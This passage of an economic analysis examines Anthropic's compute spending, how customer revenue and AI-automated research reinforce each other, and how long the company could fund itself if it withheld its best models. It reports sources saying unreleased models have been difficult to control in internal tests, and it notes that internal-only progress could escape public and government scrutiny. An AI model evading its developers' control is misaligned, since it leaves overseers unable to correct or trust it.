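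Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on Tadepalli's conclusion. The company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies growth of about 4.7-fold a year. Its total compute spending grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If research compute had been growing at that same rate, the recent faster growth would put it only about 14% above trend after a year, enough to speed up software progress by about 6%. This is much less than the conclusion requires. But these figures end in June, and Anthropic's compute spending rose by another 75% in the third quarter, so extra compute may have mattered more by October.

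The automation and research loops strengthen each other, so dividing the credit between them is partly a matter of definition. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* connects them through coding agents, which customers pay for and AI researchers use. Anthropic's sales of Claude Code help pay for chips, its researchers use Claude on those chips to improve the next model, and customers then pay more for that model.

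Most of Anthropic's compute already goes to research, and Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that paying for compute requires customer revenue. If sales fell, the research loop would eventually have fewer chips for experiments.

Research also raises the value of chips the company already owns. If a company spends 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, and its researchers find a way to serve the same model with half the compute, it saves 7.5 cents that can pay for more experiments. A better model can bring in far more than that saving, as Anthropic's coding agents did. If automated research produces such improvements sooner, it strengthens the revenue loop even though customers never use the AI researchers.

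### When the strongest models stay inside the company

The loops would separate if AI companies used their best models for research but stopped selling them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate about this at both companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult to control in internal tests. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

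Safety is the reason for the debate, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal model could still do AI research, and the company would have more chips for that research because it wouldn't need them to serve the model to customers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Withholding a model from customers wouldn't achieve this if the company used it to develop the next one faster.

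Erdil and Barnett expect AI's effects to be obvious to the public long before AI speeds up science. That order could reverse if developers withhold models from release, and the fastest progress could then happen where neither customers nor governments could easily see it.

The company would still have to cover its costs. The table estimates how long Anthropic's $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit could cover its losses. It starts from the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was about $68 billion a year and the company was spending $40 billion a year on compute and $31 billion on everything else. Other costs are held constant, while compute spending either stays constant or quadruples each year, as You finds it has been doing.

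| Revenue after the company withholds its best models | Compute spending stays flat | Compute spending grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its current level | for decades | 18 months |
| Halves every year | 3 years 4 months | 17 months |
| Stops at once | 2 years 1 month | 14 months |

If the company kept its compute spending flat, sales of its older models could support it for years. Its compute would still grow as chips improved, and the research loop might make better use of the chips it had. If it tried to keep increasing compute at the present rate, even steady revenue would keep it from running out of money for only a few extra months. So if research needs ever more experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, the revenue loop matters more to a company that withholds its models.

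These times are approximate. Anthropic's costs include pay in shares, which uses no cash, and the table excludes the money raised by its stock market listing. Lenders might cancel unused credit if sales collapsed. Cutting compute below its current level would also be difficult, because almost $70 billion of commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026.

How fast revenue fell would depend largely on competitors. OpenAI's sales stalled within months when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, and a company selling only old models could lose customers just as quickly to a rival that released a better one. If all the leading companies withheld their best models, customers would have less reason to switch. Open-weight models would keep improving, though, and would gradually reduce what customers were willing to pay for the leading companies' older models.

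Investors could extend the time by paying for compute in advance, as they did for Anthropic in early 2026. But those investors expected sales to rise within a few years. A company with a secret model would have to persuade investors that the model would eventually make money, perhaps by showing them results it kept from the public.

Some people who spoke to Mills suggest that AI companies could also earn money from their most capable models without releasing them, by selling products based on them for business, science and mathematics. For example, a drug company might pay for a list of promising molecules without getting access to the model that found them. The AI company could then decide which tasks the model took on, but it would need staff or other AI systems to check the results. It would probably also serve fewer customers than it could through open access, so it would need much more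 revenue from each one to pay for the same amount of compute.
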